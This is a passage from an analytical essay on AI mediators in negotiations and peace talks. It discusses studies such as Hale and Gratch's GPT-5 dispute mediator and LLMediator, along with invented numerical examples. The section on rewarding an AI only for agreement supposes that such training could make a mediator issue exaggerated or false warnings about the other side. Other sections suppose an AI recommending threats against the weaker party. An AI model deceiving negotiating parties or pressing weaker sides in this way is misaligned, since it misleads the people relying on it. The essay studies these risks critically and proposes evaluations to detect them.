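In the simplest version, people accept a proposal if it is closer to their ideal than the status quo is. The process stops when a majority supports one text. With the best instructions, reaching a majority took 4.8 rounds on average. It took 7.5 rounds when GPT-3.5 wrote only one combined sentence each time, and 41.8 when it wrote a random one.

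The weighting favours large groups. If three people want position 0 and one person wants position 100, the weighted average is 25. The general formula that Briman and colleagues give favours the larger group even more, because it minimises the sum of plain distances. Moving the proposal one step from 0 towards 100 takes it one step further from three people and one step closer to only one, so the formula picks 0, the larger group's own text. Briman and colleagues say the formula produces the average of 25, and they use the average in their simulations with text, but only squared distances would give that result.

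If two governments used such a program, its designer would have to decide what the weights represented. If they represented military power, the first draft would favor the stronger side. Equal weights would put the draft halfway between the two positions, whatever the fallbacks were. In the invented example, if each side ideally wanted all 100 points, equal weights would give each side 50, which the stronger side would refuse.

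The program also treats stated positions as sincere. If two sides with equal weight want 40 and 60, the halfway point is 50. But if the first side claims to want 20, the halfway point drops to 40, which is what that side really wanted. A side that fears a breakdown may not dare to exaggerate as much as its opponent. Briman and colleagues leave such strategic behaviour to future work, along with ways to limit the dominance of the majority.

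They measured how quickly a majority formed and how far the final text was, on average, from the ideal texts of the majority's members. They did not report how the people outside the majority fared, which is a serious omission for peace talks, where the agreement has to bind the people who would have voted against it.

### An AI mediator in a consumer dispute

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested AI mediators using 164 online disputes between a person and GPT-4o. The person played the seller of a basketball jersey, and GPT-4o played a buyer who believed it was the wrong jersey. They argued over a refund, the negative reviews they had posted about each other, and apologies. Beforehand, each seller divided 100 points among these issues according to how much each mattered, and could earn up to $3 extra for getting what they wanted on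 the more important ones.

An AI based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mediated 55 of the disputes, people without professional training mediated 50, and 59 had no mediator. Talks broke down in 47 percent of the disputes with an AI mediator, 54 percent of those with no mediator and 58 percent of those with a human mediator. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance.

The AI suggested trades at 38 percent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators. The more the two sides' priorities differed, the more sellers gained from having the AI rather than a human mediator. The buyers' scores showed the same pattern, but it was not statistically significant, and the result for the two sides' combined score narrowly missed significance.

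Hale and Gratch therefore measured what each side gained as well as whether they agreed. But neither side had a worse fallback than the other, because both scored zero if either walked away. In addition, the buyer was always an AI, which had nothing to lose.

Their averages show how a high combined score can come with a lopsided division. A full refund was worth 57 points to the buyer, and removing the buyer's review was worth 30.3 to the average seller, so a mediator could suggest trading one for the other. That leaves the seller's own review, which was worth 16 points to the buyer if removed and 15.7 to the seller if kept.

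| Seller's review | Buyer's points | Seller's points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays up | 57 | 46 | 103 |
| Comes down | 73 | 30.3 | 103.3 |

A mediator who cared only about the total would have the seller take the review down. That would raise the total by 0.3 points and widen the gap between the two sides from 11 points to almost 43. This calculation leaves out apologies and does not appear in Hale and Gratch's paper.

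The human and AI mediators had instructions to step in if one party made unreasonable demands that the other could not possibly meet. In a war, that instruction could work against the weaker side, because a strong government can describe almost anything it dislikes as impossible. Holst told Arafat that Israel would never accept the corridor he wanted between Gaza and the West Bank. An AI that had been given this instruction and Israel's account of its limits might well have told him the same.

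#### Softer words

The AI mediator also calmed the sellers. Another language model rated the negative emotion in their messages on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rating fell from 0.24 before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 after them. The human mediators made no significant difference. Anger in a dispute tends to provoke more anger, so a calmer tone may help both sides.

But the weaker side can also use an angry threat to show that it is ready to leave. At Oslo, Abu Ala got Israel to send officials by threatening to end the talks. *LLMediator* (Westermann, Savelka and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes a system built on GPT-4 that offers people gentler versions of their hostile messages. In one example, the writer complains about a water leak and demands a repair "or I will see you in court". In the new version, the writer hopes for a solution "before considering legal action".

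The user can still send the original. The gentler version keeps the threat but makes it sound less certain. If a court case is the user's best fallback, the other side may take it less seriously, though Westermann and colleagues did not test how recipients responded.

### Advising whom to press

A mediator might also ask an AI whom to warn or threaten. In the invented example, a threat that takes 10 points off one side's fallback raises the chance of agreement from 25 to 49 percent, whichever side is threatened. An AI that considered only the chance of agreement would have no reason to threaten one side rather than the other.

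An AI assistant that seeks agreement would have a reason to press the weaker side if the mediator also asked it to keep costs down. Suppose the mediator values an agreement at 100, and a threat against either side is worth 49 before costs. Threatening the weaker side would cost the mediator 5, while threatening the stronger side, where the mediator has a military base, would cost 20. The first threat is then worth 44 and the second 29. The AI would recommend threatening the weaker side, even if it favored neither side itself, because the costs it was given reflect the mediator's interests.

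Even if a mediator loses nothing by making threats, they may not work equally well on both sides. Suppose the stronger side relies less on the mediator, so the same threat takes only 5 points off its fallback. Threatening the stronger side then raises the chance of agreement to 36 percent, while threatening the weaker side still raises it to 49 percent. An AI that had nothing to protect and aimed only at agreement would threaten the weaker side. If the stronger side were more dependent on the mediator, as Israel was in 1975, the AI would threaten that side instead.

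These results are inferences from an invented example. A language model might not calculate in this way, and it might advise against threats altogether.

### Learning from past agreements

An archive of peace agreements contains the texts that the parties signed. It leaves out the talks that failed and usually the threats that came before a signing. An archive that included the 2006 Darfur agreement would have the text Minawi signed but not Zoellick's warning to him.

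This could distort the advice of an AI that learned from the archive. In the invented example, the weaker side gets 27.5 points in the most likely agreement if nobody has threatened it, and 22.5 if a mediator has. Suppose mediators threatened the weaker side before 60 of the 100 agreements in an archive, but not before the other 40. The weaker side's average share is then 24.5 points. An AI that proposed the usual terms would offer 24.5 points to a weaker side that nobody had threatened. That side would lose 3 points because mediators threatened other weaker sides in earlier wars.

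The direction of the error depends on which side mediators have mostly threatened. If they had mostly threatened the stronger side, the same method would offer the weaker side more than 27.5. Statistical studies of mediation record too little about the targets of threats to show which side was threatened more. A language model also might not copy typical terms, since it may respond more to the details of the conflict or to the user's instructions.

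How an AI uses the archive also matters. Michigan Public reports that the CSIS researchers trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles about each side's negotiating position. CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* describes a study that used retrieval, in which a language model looks up relevant documents when it answers a question. With retrieval, users can in principle see which agreements the model retrieved and exclude those that one side signed under threat. Tracing a single agreement's influence on a model trained on it is much harder. CSIS also combines its model with surveys of experts on the war, according to its *Will Trump's Peace Plan for Ukraine Succeed?*, so its findings do not rest on past agreements alone.

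An archive can help the weaker side too. Rebels who are afraid to disarm could ask an AI for examples of outside security guarantees in earlier agreements, and use them to answer a mediator who says such guarantees are unrealistic.

### Rewarding an AI only for agreement

In Kydd's model, a mediator who cares only about avoiding war always warns that the other side will probably fight, whatever the mediator has learned. A developer could give an AI the same incentive without meaning to make it deceptive. Training that rewards the system whenever two parties agree will reinforce whatever messages tend to produce agreement, and these may include frightening predictions.

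The argument also requires that the AI can make claims about the other side's intentions, that its training does not penalise false ones, and that the listener believes them. Kydd's listener does not believe the mediator, because it knows what the mediator wants, but a government that uses an AI from an outside supplier may not know what the developer rewarded in training. A government may not even know that it is dealing with an AI. Bergen and Kraus told their system not to mention that it was an AI when it introduced itself, though it had to answer honestly if someone asked.

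Even an AI that exaggerated would not necessarily press the weaker side, because the side Kydd's mediator tries to frighten may be the stronger one.

The experiments do not test whether an AI rewarded for agreement would exaggerate. Hale and Gratch told their AI to be neutral and to guide the parties to a voluntary agreement, but they did not train it on the results. Westermann and colleagues told GPT-4 to seek a settlement acceptable to both parties without taking sides. The human mediators in Hale and Gratch's experiment came closer to the incentive in Kydd's model, because they earned a bonus of $1.50 to $3 only if the parties agreed, although the bonus also depended partly on how much the parties gained together. Hale and Gratch did not measure whether any of the mediators exaggerated.

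### A mediator with no aid or allies

There are also reasons to expect less pressure from an AI. It has no aid to withhold and no alliance to protect. It could not have stopped supplying intelligence to Ukraine or told Sadat that he would lose America's friendship. It also would not hurry the talks because its political party faced an election, as Holst's did in September 1993.

The Oslo talks suggest a limit to this argument. Norway also had little to withhold, but Holst pressed the PLO by passing on Israel's terms as friendly advice. An AI assistant could do the same if one government supplied most of its information.

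An AI may also be tied to a particular country. At the conference where Dmitriev spoke, Putin announced that Russia would continue to develop "sovereign" AI, according to Defence24. Ukraine would be very unlikely to accept a Russian model as mediator, and Russia might object to an American one.

In the model by Hörner and colleagues, the mediator has to commit to walking away from some talks, which is hard for a government that badly wants a deal. A simple program might do this more reliably, because it could follow a published rule and both sides could inspect the code. But they would also have to believe that the program's operator would not step in once the talks had failed.

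#### Instructions about fairness

A developer can tell an AI to weigh fairness, but in the invented example this lowers the chance of agreement, because the stronger side is more likely to refuse an offer that gives the weaker side more.

| Proposed division (stronger to weaker) | Chance that both accept | Stronger side's average result | Weaker side's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72.5 to 27.5 | 25% | 63.1 | 18.1 |
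| 70 to 30 | 24% | 62.4 | 18.6 |
| 65 to 35 | 16% | 60.8 | 18.2 |
| 50 to 50 | 0% | 60.0 | 15.0 |

Moving 2.5 points to the weaker side lowers the chance of agreement by only one percentage point and improves that side's average result. Insisting on an equal split would prevent an agreement, and the war would continue. An AI could therefore favour the weaker side slightly while barely reducing the chance of peace, but it could not cancel out the difference in power through drafting alone.

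A developer could also have the AI show how much each side gains from a proposal, but the gains depend on which fallback they are measured from. At 72.5 to 27.5, each side gets 12.5 points more than its fallback. If a threat from the mediator lowers the weaker side's fallback from 15 to 5, the likeliest agreement becomes 77.5 to 22.5. Each side then gains 17.5 points over its current fallback, so the agreement looks equal and even seems better for the weaker side than the earlier one. But the weaker side gains only 7.5 points over its original fallback.

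If an AI compared each side's terms with what that side could now expect without a deal, the comparison would not show the pressure from the mediator's threats. To show it, the AI would have to use what each side could have expected without a deal before the mediator made any threats.

### Testing an AI with unequal fallbacks

Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, in *AI and the Future of Mediation*, recommend evaluations designed for mediation and a narrow pilot of a scenario simulator. They also want political judgement to stay with people. Human judgement alone would not protect the weaker side, since people applied the pressure at Abuja and Dayton. An evaluation could test directly for one-sided pressure.

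Researchers could adapt Hale and Gratch's design to test this. Two people would play the buyer and the seller. As a fallback if the talks failed, one of them, chosen at random, would receive $2 and the other 50 cents. The AI mediator would know both amounts, and could send private warnings and take 50 cents off one side's fallback. Researchers would instruct one version of the mediator only to get an agreement, and another to also consider how much each side gained over its original fallback. They would record whom the AI warned, whether the warnings were true, whom it penalised and what each side earned.

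To separate weakness from dependence, some disputes would need a different rule, under which the AI could reduce only the fallback of the side with the $2. If it penalised that side, it would be pressing the party that was stronger but more dependent on the mediator, as Washington did with Israel in 1975. If it favoured penalising the weaker side even where both penalties worked equally well, the wish for an agreement would not explain its choice. Researchers would then have to look for another cause, such as a pattern the AI had learned from accounts of human mediators.
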